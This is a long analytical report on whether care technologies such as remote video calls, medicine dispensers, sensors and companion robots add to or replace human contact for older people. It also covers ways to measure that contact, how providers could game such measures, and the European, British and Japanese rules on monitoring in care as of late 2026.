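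That target does not distinguish between adding contact and removing it. A team that makes 100 visits a week can reach 12% by replacing 12 of them with calls, or by keeping all 100 and adding 14 calls. The auditors found that nobody had monitored how the technology affected clients' health or well-being, or measured how much staff time it freed. Relatives were mostly positive, but some worried that fewer home visits would make clients lonelier.

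Finland's national statistics can also hide the shift from home visits to remote calls. *Vanhuspalvelujen tila 2025* (Saske, Josefsson and Karttunen, 2026) counts a call as "client time" from the moment it connects, and a visit from the moment the worker arrives. A worker who drives for ten minutes and stays for 30 spends 75% of that time with a client. Three ten-minute calls in a row would bring the share close to 100% without the worker meeting anyone in person.

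According to the same report, only 52% of home care units delivered at least the hours they had planned for clients in October 2025. A call adds contact when the provider would otherwise miss a visit.

Video can also introduce clients to each other, which an ordinary home visit does not. Päijät-Hämeen hyvinvointialue's *Etähoiva ja teknologiayksikkö* (2026) describes a service in southern Finland that offers a shared video lunch every weekday, as well as bingo, music requests and chair exercises. The county had 130 devices in use in January 2026 and made about 5,500 calls a month, or 1.4 a day per device. It does not report how many clients joined the group sessions. In Helsinki, relatives can also call clients on the care tablet, and clients can contact their own care worker, according to the City of Helsinki's *The home care family subscription feature*.

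Some people find the calls good company. *Remote home care provides elderly people with security and joy* (2023), published by Western Uusimaa wellbeing services county, describes Anneli Rautiainen, a client who has friends and family but still finds the calls invaluable because she loves being with other people. She is only one client, and the account is the provider's own publicity, but it does show that for someone who enjoys talking and can manage the screen, a call need not be a poor substitute for a visit.

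### A dispenser in place of a medication visit

A medicine dispenser releases each dose at a set time and alerts staff if the client does not take it. In Päijät-Häme, 614 clients had dispensers, which released 47,867 doses a month, or between two and three a day for each client. Not every dose replaced a visit, because some clients could have taken some of their tablets without help, and others would have had a worker there at that hour anyway.

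Most of these doses are given without the conversation that a video call involves. Staff released 2,772 doses a month remotely. The county also offers supervision by video, so clients can have human contact as well as a dispenser. Clients quoted by Päijät-Hämeen hyvinvointialue call the machine easy to use and polite, and like not having to remember their medicine. Clients with a dispenser also don't have to wait at home for someone to give them their tablets.

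Managers in North Ostrobothnia said that dispensers made medication safer, but the county's incident reports showed no clear fall in medication errors between 2023 and 2024. Reported errors fell slightly in some areas and rose in others. This is weak evidence against dispensers, because only about 20% of clients had one and the number grew by just 6% between June 2023 and June 2024. Staff may also report errors more carefully in some areas than in others. Pohde adds that relatives liked the machines because they no longer had to take responsibility for the medicines.

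### Robot cleaners and behaviour sensors

Danish municipalities have offered robot vacuum cleaners to clients who would otherwise get help with their floors. A robot can vacuum every day instead of once a fortnight, and the client can decide when. But it does not clean the bathroom or change the bed, and someone still has to lift chairs and empty the dust container. The cleaner has more time for these tasks if the municipality cancels only the vacuuming, but if it cancels the whole visit, the client loses that help and perhaps an hour with another person.

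Päijät-Häme has also tried a toilet that washes and dries the user. The county hopes it will reduce home visits or move them out of the busiest hours, although only two clients were actively using it. Privacy is a particularly good reason to use a machine here, since many people would rather not have someone help them in the toilet.

Behaviour sensors can affect visits less directly. Some English councils have placed motion and door sensors in people's homes while deciding how much care to fund. If the sensors show that a client reaches the kitchen each morning, the council may conclude that they need no breakfast visit. But movement in the kitchen does not show whether the client ate or wanted company. The sensors can also support a request for more care, for example by showing that someone walks about for much of the night.

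In Päijät-Häme, software called Gillie makes a similar assessment from a wider range of data, combining visit notes and measurements with alerts from dispensers and alarm phones. It learns over two or three weeks what is normal for each client, then flags changes and estimates whether the person can still manage at home. The county says it predicts up to half of emergency hospital visits, but judging how useful the predictions are would also require the number of false warnings.

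Staff describe practical benefits. One client often used the alarm phone shortly before a visit was due, and changing the visit time reduced the alarms. Another agreed to a wash after the software flagged how long it had been since the last one. Both responses needed a worker in the home. The software also depends on notes that workers write after visits, so a provider that cuts visits to clients it thinks need less attention may also have less information about them.

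### Did the client choose it?

Swedish municipalities offer similar cameras on different terms. Bodens kommun's *Remote care camera* presents one as an option that clients can apply for if they do not want to risk being woken, prefer not to have visits or feel uncomfortable letting in strangers. In Linköping the camera is the default, and clients who do not want it must decline it. The municipality promises to meet their needs in another way, but someone who relies on the service may still hesitate to refuse.

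Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen, 2018) interviewed people in a few municipalities. It found that care technology had benefited clients, relatives and staff, but that it was unclear how the municipalities made sure clients consented to cameras and location alarms. In North Ostrobothnia in 2023, 88.1% of services for older people said their staff were at least fairly willing to use new technology, but only 37.7% of home care units said their clients were fairly willing.

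A client can also have fewer home visits from the start. Pohde's *Omavalvontasuunnitelman seurantaraportti* (2026) explains that new clients in North Ostrobothnia usually begin with a period of rehabilitation at home, during which staff assess whether they need remote care. A client who starts with video calls will not appear in a comparison of visits before and after the change. They may also be content with the calls partly because they have never had visits instead.

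Screening makes client satisfaction harder to interpret. Päijät-Häme tests each new video client with trial calls in the first week. It considers the service unsuitable for people whose delusions make them hide the device or feel anxious about being watched, but it does not exclude people with dementia as a group. This is sensible protection for clients, but it also means that those who remain are more likely to be satisfied than the full group offered the service. None of the Swedish or Finnish results above compares clients who asked for the change with clients whose provider proposed it.

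### Older people and care workers on being monitored

For *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* (2026), Johnson, Chen and colleagues interviewed eight Americans who had lived for 9 to 12 months with a radar sensor in the ceiling and a pendant fall detector. Four had dementia. The paper is about growing old in a place of one's choosing, but all eight lived in long-term care facilities, some of which offered largely independent living.

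Most participants felt safer with the sensors and rarely thought about them. Eliza, who had fallen before, was sorry when they were removed at the end of the study. Stacy disliked being watched by something that "has no heart", but came to accept it as a way to avoid the danger of falling. Murray said the technology could alert someone to come, but "I think I'd have to have a human." The participants valued monitoring when it brought a person to help them, so they might not approve of monitoring that keeps that person away. The sample did not include people who had refused the sensors or given them up early.

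Care workers were more worried about how the systems would affect their jobs. In *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026), 24 American workers discussed an imagined system of home sensors, a voice assistant and an app for carers. The 18 home care aides feared that it could reduce their hours or threaten their jobs. They also expected that they would have to learn the system and help clients use it. The six nursing assistants, who worked in care facilities, were less concerned about being replaced but thought it could create extra work.

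Both groups saw that sensors could document difficult working conditions, such as those aides face alone in a client's home. The same data could also lead employers to misinterpret what a worker was doing. These are predictions about a system that did not exist, and all 18 aides were Pacific Islanders, so the study cannot show how common the concerns are. If the aides are right about their hours, however, their clients would also lose some time with them.

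### A sensor where nobody was checking

In the Luyang district of Hefei, China, a government programme has installed door sensors and smoke detectors for more than 600 people who live alone, most of them aged 80 or over. Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) reports that a community worker receives an alert if a door sensor registers no activity for 24 hours. Relatives, community workers and local officials share responsibility for following up. The system produces around a dozen alerts a day, an average of about one per person every 50 days.

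A 24-hour limit would be far too slow for a client who used to get four visits a day, because someone who fell just after closing the door could lie on the floor until the next day. But the district's ageing director told Xinhua that staff could hardly find such risks through inspections alone. A sensor that brings help after a day is better than no daily check, and even a false alert may prompt someone to ring or knock.

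The report, from China's state news agency Xinhua, does not state how many alerts were real emergencies or whether families visited less after the sensors were installed. Families could visit less even if the government cancelled no visits. But the programme does not replace a home care service, so the loss of contact in the four-visit example does not apply.

### The case for replacing visits

Some home visits are unwelcome. Swedish clients often have many different workers, and someone who wakes to find an unfamiliar one in the bedroom may not regard the visit as company. A camera switched on for a few moments can be less intrusive. Someone who sleeps well, takes the right tablets from a dispenser and sees friends in the afternoon may reasonably want fewer care visits. Keeping every visit for social contact would give this client less control over the day.

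Staff time matters most in rural areas. In Askersund, a small Swedish municipality, night staff cover the whole area and spend many hours driving. According to a test report published by Region Örebro län, cameras let the same staff carry out more tasks in clients' homes and take more breaks. In nearby Ljusnarsberg, Tallberg (2024) expects cameras to free workers' "warming hands" for the people who need them most. A worker who doesn't have to drive for half an hour to check on someone who is asleep may be able to help a frightened client sooner.

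Some evidence suggests that such savings allow more visits. In North Ostrobothnia, home care workers made just over 11 visits per shift in the summer of 2024, up from just under 10 in 2017. The auditors attribute the increase to remote care and the scheduling system. Workers may be driving less, but they may also be making shorter visits. Pohde already tracks how long visits last, so it could check whether the clients with the greatest needs now get more time.

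## Do robots and chat programs built for company add to human contact or replace it?

Companion robots and chat programs are meant to provide company, whereas cameras and medicine dispensers take over the tasks of a visit, and any loss of company is a side effect. A home that buys a companion robot or chat program has made residents' social life its target instead of leaving it out, but it still needs a way to measure success and still decides what staff do while a resident is busy with the machine.

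### What the devices do

Robot animals such as Paro respond to people without using words. Paro weighs about as much as a newborn baby, so residents can hold it on their laps.

Pepper is a talking humanoid robot about four feet tall that can play music, videos and games and call relatives. For *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021), engineers gave it databases on English, Indian and Japanese culture. With an English resident, it might start by talking about football or Hollywood films, then change the subject depending on the resident's answers.

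Some conversational devices have no body beyond a loudspeaker. Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, explain that older voice assistants could only match commands to a fixed list. When one user mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the device said it didn't know how to help. A device based on a large language model can respond to almost anything and keep a conversation going for dozens of turns. The team is now testing one called Robin in an assisted living community. It starts a conversation twice a day, at times the user chooses, and can mention activities in the building. The conversation can still be shallow. A former English teacher said Robin talked about her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a set of study guides.

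### Paro against a toy

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest Paro trial, which included 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned nine homes to Paro, ten to a Paro with its robotic features switched off, and nine to usual care. In the first two groups, a research assistant gave each resident the seal to use as they liked for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks. The researchers measured engagement with the seal, mood and agitation, mostly by coding video, but did not measure loneliness or total time with other people.

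Residents looked at the working Paro robot more than at the switched-off one, a difference the researchers call medium (0.61 standard deviations). They also talked to it a little more (0.29). In the first week the working robot gave them more pleasure, but by week five the difference was no longer significant. After ten weeks the two groups did not differ significantly in mood or agitation. Compared with usual care, the working robot increased pleasure and reduced agitation in video observations, but both effects were small (0.20 and 0.12). Staff ratings of agitation showed no difference between any of the groups, although many staff did not complete them.

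The measure most relevant to company was how much residents used the seal to engage with someone else. They did this far less than they looked at it or handled it, and the working robot had no significant advantage over the toy. The trial gave the robot little chance to help in this way, because Moyle and colleagues ran the sessions without a facilitator to separate the seal's effect from a person's. They conclude that a soft toy may be good enough when money is short, and that homes should use Paro when staff are busy, but not to replace staff time.

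Comparing a robot with a human visitor is a harder test than comparing it with a toy. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, gave 45 patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour sessions with Paro, while 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. The outcomes were again agitation and pain, which don't show whether patients had better company. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a more direct comparison, a Canadian pilot in which 19 people with Alzheimer's disease talked to a robot. Most liked it, but these conversations were shorter than those with a person and had more misunderstandings.

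### Two weeks with Pepper

The CARESSES trial took place in eight English care homes and one Japanese one. Some residents used the culturally adapted Pepper robot, some used a version that made less-informed guesses about their interests, and the rest received usual care. Those with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks. The table shows average scores for the 33 residents who completed the trial. Emotional well-being is scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and loneliness from 8 (least lonely) to 32 (most lonely).

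| Group | Residents | Well-being before | Well-being after | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Pepper | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Less adapted Pepper | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | 15.7 | 16.5 |

Emotional well-being rose six points among residents with the adapted robot and fell 15 points among those receiving usual care. The difference was significant, but most of it came from the fall in the usual-care group. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have been disappointed not to get a robot. Emotional well-being was also the only one of 12 outcomes to show a significant difference, so the result could be due to chance. The changes in loneliness were not significant.

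The researchers asked staff to work as usual and not to rely on the robot. This protected residents, but it meant the trial could not show whether staff would visit less once a home owned a Pepper.

### Conversational devices and loneliness

In one of the best recent trials, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) tested a small talking robot called BOCCO emo with lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. They randomly assigned 73 people to four weeks with the robot or to no robot, and analysed the 68 who completed the study. Participants could speak to the robot at any hour, and it read out replies written by trained operators. Relatives could send messages too.

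On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.1 points more with the robot than without it (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9), and WHO-5 well-being scores rose by 1.9 points more. The researchers had planned the trial around a seven-point difference in loneliness, so the benefit was smaller than they had thought meaningful. Participants also knew whether they had a robot. Murayama and Takase expect similar results from automated robots, but report that participants found the conversations more authentic because people wrote the replies. The trial is therefore better evidence for a staffed message service than for a chat program.

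Evidence on automated devices is weaker. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment. Loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation in the ten studies the team could pool, but this figure compares people before and after they used a device, with no control group. People who join a study when they are unusually lonely may improve anyway. The pooled result also doesn't cover large language models, because the only study that used one did not report the averages needed for pooling.

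*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled only randomised trials. Three of them measured loneliness, with 95 people in each arm. The estimated effect of the devices was a reduction in loneliness, but the interval ran from a very large reduction to a large increase.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) examined the use of chat programs outside trials, surveying 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, of whom 39.3% used AI for company. Users scored about 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than similar non-users. The difference was 1.6 points among people with few human ties and 0.7 among those with many. However, users who depended more on the AI emotionally were lonelier. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show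 whether dependence made people lonelier or lonely people became more dependent.

### Something to talk about, or a reason to stay away?

A robot could increase human contact by giving people something to talk about. It could also reduce contact if staff and relatives see that a resident is occupied and visit less, or if the resident prefers the robot to other people. Both could happen in the same home. A weekly group session with Paro might be lively while residents see less of staff during the rest of the week, and recording only the session would miss that decline.

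Several studies support the view that robots add to human contact. In *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, a recreational officer found that a robot pet was a good way to start a conversation with residents who stayed in their rooms, including some who would not normally let staff in. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese study that counted conversations before and after a talking robot called Sota arrived in a nursing home. The average number with care workers rose from 11.3 to 14.5, and with other residents from 1.5 to 10.3. But the study followed only two residents for four days, when the robot was still new. In a Norwegian study of group sessions with Paro, a robot seal, residents spent 0.8% of the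 time smiling or laughing at each other in week 2 and 1.5% in week 10, while they talked less to the seal.

Wang and colleagues conclude that 15 of their 16 studies show that robots can enhance social interaction, but they count interaction with the robot as well as with people. One of the 15 is the Australian trial, in which residents looked at and talked to Paro more but did not use it significantly more to engage with others. The remaining study, a 16-week British trial of robot cats and dogs, found no significant difference in residents' communication.

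The Tokyo trial is the best direct test of replacement. Murayama and Takase asked participants how often they met or spoke by phone with friends, neighbours and relatives. With the robot, the average went from 36.6 to 36.8 contacts a month, and without it from 37.3 to 37.4. So participants became less lonely without seeing or hearing from other people more often, even though some said the robot had given them something to discuss with friends. The data do not rule out a rise or fall of nearly eight contacts a month, about a fifth of the total, and a few weeks may be too short for relatives to change their habits. Murayama and Takase also did not ask about contact with care workers, whose visits a provider could cut.

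A later analysis by the same researchers, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (2026), found that loneliness fell more among people who had less contact to begin with. This part of the research had no control group, so the robot may not have caused the decrease. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 people living alone that reported improvements in both social isolation and loneliness. In interviews, participants credited the robot's companionship, so they may have felt less isolated without seeing more people.

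The evidence that devices reduce contact consists mostly of people's fears that they will. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how 45 people with cognitive impairment used generative AI. The researchers interviewed 31 of them and 14 carers, seven of whom were doctors. Carers worried that frequent conversations with AI could displace relationships that were already fragile, and one doctor feared that these relationships would become "even weaker". Meng and colleagues did not measure contact and say that the concern is not direct evidence of displacement. According to the scoping review, some people in London and Osaka who discussed a robot based on a language model had the same worry.

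Whether a robot replaces human contact depends on what the resident would otherwise be doing. In the German care homes, residents with dementia had no social interaction most of the time, so if Paro fills some of that time, it takes nothing away from human contact. Robots are more likely to replace contact when a home introduces them to save work. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* examines the "double-benefit argument", the claim that such devices improve well-being and save carers effort. These benefits can conflict. If Paro helps mainly because a worker sits down and talks about it with the resident, the home saves no time. The home could save time by leaving the resident alone with Paro, but the Australian trial suggests that a toy would then be nearly as good for mood.

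Carers also do much that a companion robot cannot. Momotaz Begum, who develops home robots for people with dementia, told the Associated Press that a carer "does way more than social companionship" (ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026)). Companion robots are therefore unlikely to replace visits for washing and dressing.

### When minutes of use become the target

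Conversational devices automatically record how often and how long people use them, so a supplier can easily present use as proof of companionship. Zubatiy and colleagues at first treated high use as success when they put Google Home speakers in the homes of 26 people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners and logged 9,328 interactions. They then found that some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they kept repeating requests that had failed. In a related test of medication reminders, about 38% of users' interactions came from such misunderstandings. The team now recommends giving more weight to what users say about a device than to usage counts.

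Long use is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that a resident loved the robot or that nobody offered anything else to do. In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, staff in four British homes kept diaries on robot pets. The average interaction lasted 3.9 hours, and some residents kept a pet with them all day and night. The most common reasons for use were entertainment, anxiety, agitation and boredom. In 109 entries, staff gave company as a reason seven times and loneliness three times.

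Suppose one home uses a robot for half an hour a day in a group with a staff member. Another leaves it with residents for three hours a day, and staff spend 20 minutes less with each of them. The second home reports six times as much use, although its residents have lost human contact. This repeats the original fault, even though the device is meant to be social. Usage figures can also miss a benefit. If Robin mentions a lunch downstairs and the resident goes without replying, the log shows no response, but the resident has company.

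Some of the systems discussed in interviews by Meng and colleagues deliberately limit use by ending long conversations, suggesting a break or encouraging the user to contact family. One man whose doctor had recommended such a program joked that "the robot will actually push me away". A supplier paid by the minute would have little reason to include such limits. But a limit also overrides what the user wants at that moment. One woman said she sometimes didn't want to stop because it felt as if someone was keeping her company. Encouraging her to contact other people helps only if someone is available to talk.

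## How can residents' interests be made to count in these systems?

Measuring how much company and control residents have has little effect unless a poor result changes what the provider buys, how it schedules staff or what a payer will fund. There are at least six ways to tie these decisions to the results. There is little direct evidence on them because trials of care AI seldom test the rules under which a home uses it.

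### Six remedies and how providers could game them

A provider could agree before installation to stop using a system if residents' contact with other people, or their control over their day, falls by a set amount. Without such a rule, a system that saves hours and causes no incidents will probably stay. The Melbourne alarm trial set such a limit in advance, but for falls. The easiest way to game such a rule is to choose a measure that the system is unlikely to fail. WHO-5 scores and total ASCOT scores can both rise while residents lose company, so contact and control need separate limits. Someone outside the home should also fix the list of residents to be assessed beforehand, so that the home cannot leave out those who do badly.

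A minimum of in-person contact for each resident would protect those whose lack of contact doesn't show up in averages. A home can meet Japan's 3:1 staffing ratio while a quiet resident who needs little help sees almost nobody. But a minimum set only in minutes could be met without one proper conversation. Encounters with staff in the Sydney homes averaged 84 seconds, so 11 of them would satisfy a 15-minute minimum. A better rule would require, for example, ten unbroken minutes a day with no care task, while the resident is awake. In a home with 60 residents, this would take ten staff hours a day. Residents must be free to decline, but hurried staff could then record refusals that never happened. Someone from outside the home could check by asking a few residents each month.

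A rule requiring homes to spend the hours saved by a new system on direct care would stop them from using the system to cut that care. None of the English night-monitoring projects reported such a rule. Claimed savings are a poor basis for it because staff can overestimate them, as nurses did in the German record-keeping study. A home could also reduce hours by not replacing staff who resign, then say that it had cut nothing. Payers could instead compare a home's paid care hours per resident with the previous year's, and occasionally use a time study to check that staff have not moved those hours into indirect work. But a home that cannot cut hours must find the money for the system elsewhere. A payer could let it keep part of the saving, though residents would then gain less.

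In home care, a provider could set a hard limit in its scheduling software on how many different workers each client meets in a fortnight. Some research models already treat continuity this way. The limit has to apply to each client because an average of eight can include someone who meets 20. Sweden published its average, but the number still rose. A provider could meet the limit by turning away clients who need many visits, or by missing visits when the usual workers are ill, so it should also publish refusals and missed visits.

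Homes could report conversation separately from washing, dressing and other direct care. Researchers already do this with tools such as QUIS, but none of the five English deployments published a figure for conversation. If managers reward the total amount of conversation, staff may log a few words during a wash or talk to residents who would rather be left alone. Microphones would give a more complete count but would seriously intrude on privacy. Observers who visit on a few random days are a better choice. They should also record the time residents spend with each other and with visitors, since staff are only some of the people most residents see.

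Finally, people who do not work for the provider or the supplier could do the rating, as researchers and inspectors already do. This would avoid the bias in staff-rated scores, but homes can still prepare for a visit, so raters need to arrive unannounced. Relatives are an imperfect substitute because they may see the home only during visiting hours, and some will hesitate to criticise the people who look after their family member.

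### A test before and after installation

*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for England's Social Care Institute for Excellence, reports that the people consulted found time savings easier to demonstrate than effects on well-being. Several also discouraged long pilots with no clear measure of success. The briefing draws on six discussions with suppliers and sector bodies and one meeting of 54 people, mostly from local authorities, so it is a guide to current concerns, not a survey. A home could address both problems with a test lasting about four months.

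Suppose a home with 60 residents is about to install bed sensors, and a similar home run by the same company will get them six months later. The second home is the comparison. An outsider draws 30 residents at random from each home, including people with dementia and people cared for in bed. As in the German MEDLO study, independent observers check each resident's social contact every 20 minutes from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on two days, which gives 72 observations per resident. If each observer follows ten residents, a round takes six observer-days per home.

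The observers also ask residents, if they can answer, whether they have enough company and enough control over their day. The homes report the number of paid care hours, falls and times staff woke residents at night. Twelve weeks after installation, when the novelty should have worn off, the observers repeat everything on the same days of the week. They follow the original residents, including any who refused the sensor, and report separately on those who have died or moved.

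Both homes agree beforehand that the test has failed if the share of observations with contact falls by more than five percentage points relative to the comparison home. Five points is 36 minutes of a 12-hour day. If the test fails, the company restores the old rota at once and does not install the system anywhere else until contact recovers. The results in the table are invented.

| Measure | Sensor home, before → after | Comparison home, before → after | Difference between the changes |
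|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime observations with social contact | 28% → 22% | 27% → 28% | −7 points |
| Residents who say they have enough control | 60% → 62% | 58% → 60% | None |
| Paid care hours per resident per day | 2.4 → 2.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.2 hours |
| Times staff woke each resident per night | 2.0 → 0.8 | 2.0 → 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Falls per 1,000 resident-days | 4.0 → 3.4 | 4.1 → 4.0 | −0.5 |

The home has failed, even though its residents sleep with fewer interruptions and fall slightly less often. The reason may be that it cut 12 minutes of care per resident per day, or 12 hours a day across the home. It can restore those hours, leave the sensors on at night and repeat the observations a month later. If contact recovers, the rota was probably the problem and the sensors can stay. If it doesn't, the home should switch the sensors off and bring back the night checks.

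The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose that individual residents' results vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 12 points for reasons unrelated to the sensors. The comparison has a standard error of 12 × √(2/30), or about 3.1 points. A harmless system would fail about one time in 20, and one that reduced residents' contact by ten points would fail about 19 times in 20. A system that reduced contact by exactly five points, the limit, would fail only half the time. The calculation also leaves out events that affect a whole home, such as a flu outbreak or a good manager leaving. An inspector could reduce both problems by combining results from several pairs of homes.

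Because observers cannot follow home care clients all day, a provider could use 14 days of visit logs to compare time with a worker in the home, the number of different workers, and the longest gap between visits during waking hours. The provider would still need to ask clients whether they minded any changes, since the logs don't record contact with friends and family.

### Who can agree to monitoring?

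A person with dementia may still be able to decide whether to have a sensor in their room. Under the Mental Capacity Act, which covers England and Wales, capacity depends on the particular decision. Someone who can't manage their own money may still understand that a device will tell staff when they get out of bed. If a resident cannot decide even with help, an attorney or court-appointed deputy with authority over welfare can decide for them. Otherwise the provider must decide in the resident's best interests, taking account of their wishes and consulting those close to them. Relatives without legal authority cannot consent on the resident's behalf. Monitoring that is part of keeping a resident confined may need separate legal authorisation.

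England's Care Quality Commission, in its guidance on cameras and other surveillance, expects providers to document consent, review it regularly and make clear that nobody will be disadvantaged for refusing. That promise is hard to keep once a home plans its staffing around sensors. Suppose that six of 60 residents refuse and each needs five checks a night, at five minutes a check. The home then needs two and a half hours of staff time every night, which it may already have cut. Staff will be tempted to skip the checks or press the six to change their minds. A home that wants consent to be voluntary should therefore budget for refusals before it changes the rota. An inspector can ask how many residents have refused and what they receive instead. If nobody has refused, residents may all be content, or they may not know that they can refuse.

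Residents can consent to some monitoring without accepting all of it. Family Action's *The Use of Surveillance Technology*, a handbook for care staff, suggests turning devices off at certain times, moving cameras away from personal care and using door sensors where these would be enough. Families can also ask to install their own camera, but *CCTV in care homes*, a guide for relatives, explains that the home may refuse after weighing the resident's wishes and safety against the privacy of staff, visitors and other residents.

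A residents' or family council can take up questions that individual consent forms leave out, such as whether cameras belong in the lounge, which alerts are on by default, how the saved hours are used, and what result would count as failing the test. It cannot consent on behalf of an individual. Its legal power varies by country. American nursing homes must consider a council's recommendations and explain their response, but need not adopt them. Dutch providers need their client council's consent for some policies on quality and safety. Councils tend to attract fitter residents and more active families, and a family may choose safety where the resident would choose privacy.

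### The law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information special protection. Before a sensor records an identifiable resident's falls or breathing, the provider needs a lawful basis under Article 6 and a further condition under Article 9. Explicit consent can meet both requirements, but so can other grounds, including one for providing health or social care. The UK has kept similar rules. *Use of CCTV in care homes*, a British guide, explains that homes relying on consent must make it easy to withdraw, and that they need another basis when a resident cannot give it. Data protection law therefore doesn't give every resident a veto, but it requires an impact assessment where the risk is high and limits providers to the data they need. For example, a home that films bedrooms to detect falls should be able to explain why a depth sensor would not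 be enough.

The EU's AI Act allows "high-risk" systems if they meet extra requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. These requirements do not yet apply, because an amendment published on EUR-Lex in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

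Whether a care system will count as high-risk depends on its purpose. The table applies the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and the companion draft on products, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026).

| System | Likely status | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| AI that public authorities use to share out home care hours | High-risk | December 2027 |
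| AI that assigns shifts using workers' punctuality or ratings | High-risk | December 2027 |
| AI that assigns visits only by availability, qualifications and location | Usually not high-risk | – |
| Fall detector covered by EU product law that requires an outside safety assessment, as for some medical devices | High-risk | August 2028 |
| Other fall detectors and bed sensors | Usually not high-risk | – |

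A sensor can move into the first row if a municipality feeds its readings into a program that decides how many hours a client gets, because the draft treats the combination as one system. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The drafts are not binding, and the Commission has said it will adopt final versions by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy.

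The amendment leaves large gaps. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private care home that buys a system before the duties begin may therefore never use one that has to meet them. The amendment also moved machinery, which includes some care robots, to a part of the Act where most requirements will come through the industry's own safety rules. The Commission had proposed the same move for medical devices, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports, but the amendment left those where they were. Even a system that complies fully could leave residents without company, because it can accurately apply a bad rule.

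British guidance relies mainly on existing care regulations. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, updated in May 2026, lists de-personalised care among the risks of AI. CQC expects providers to keep human oversight and offer non-digital routes to care where people need them, but it does not approve individual products. The government plans national standards for care technology, and NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital care technologies* describes work to adapt the health service's rules on evidence to products such as falls sensors. The new standards are an opportunity to ask suppliers for results on residents' control and social contact, since suppliers will have little reason to measure anything beyond falls and staff time if the standards cover only those.

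Japan has written more of its guidance into the rules on how care homes are run. Homes have until the end of March 2027 to set up a committee on residents' safety, quality of care and the burden on staff. The committee could order the kind of test described above, but if its members are all managers and staff, it could also approve a staff cut without hearing from a resident.

### Does any of this help an understaffed home?

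Critics object that consent forms and better design do not solve the main problem. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* (Berridge and Grigorovich, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts which residents with dementia will become aggressive. Overcrowding, boredom and staff shortages can all provoke aggression, but the software treats the resident as the cause. The home may then restrict or medicate that person when it should have changed the conditions. Training the software on more varied data would not help, because it would still monitor the resident instead of the conditions. The paper draws on scholars who argue that people should sometimes refuse such systems instead of trying to improve them.

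According to the same paper, Black and Hispanic residents in the United States are more likely than white residents to live in homes with few staff. If such homes rely most on sensors, the residents with the least choice of home will find it hardest to refuse them. The paper is theoretical and limited to North America, and by its own account there is no clear picture of how nursing homes use the technology. Its argument about causes is stronger than its evidence on how often the harm occurs.

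Better design can still prevent some problems. In *Navigating artificial intelligence in care homes*, Neves, Omori and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 care staff, advocates and developers, and found that developers lacked experience of how homes work from day to day. A developer who had spent a night on shift might not build an alert that needs a worker who isn't there, but developers can't fix the staff shortage itself.

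Care unions blame the staff shortage on pay and conditions. In Social Europe's *Robots in social care* (2024), Samantha Howe of the European Federation of Public Service Unions and the researcher Karol Florek argue that machines cannot fix a shortage that comes from undervaluing care work. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but Howe and Florek favour digital records and better communication systems, which they say give staff more time with residents. They also cite a survey of 3,800 Finnish care workers, who were most willing to accept robots for tasks that involve no direct care and least willing for tasks that involve touch.

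Providers who cannot recruit can reasonably reply that a manager with nobody to cover a shift has to choose between a sensor and an unwatched corridor. Higher wages might attract applicants, but a home that depends on publicly set fees may be unable to pay them, and hiring a worker from another home leaves that home short. The British government also argues that the technology helps residents directly. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Services* credits AI devices such as the Nobi lamp with preventing between 37% and 49% of falls and long waits on the floor, a stronger claim than the before-and-after evaluations can support.

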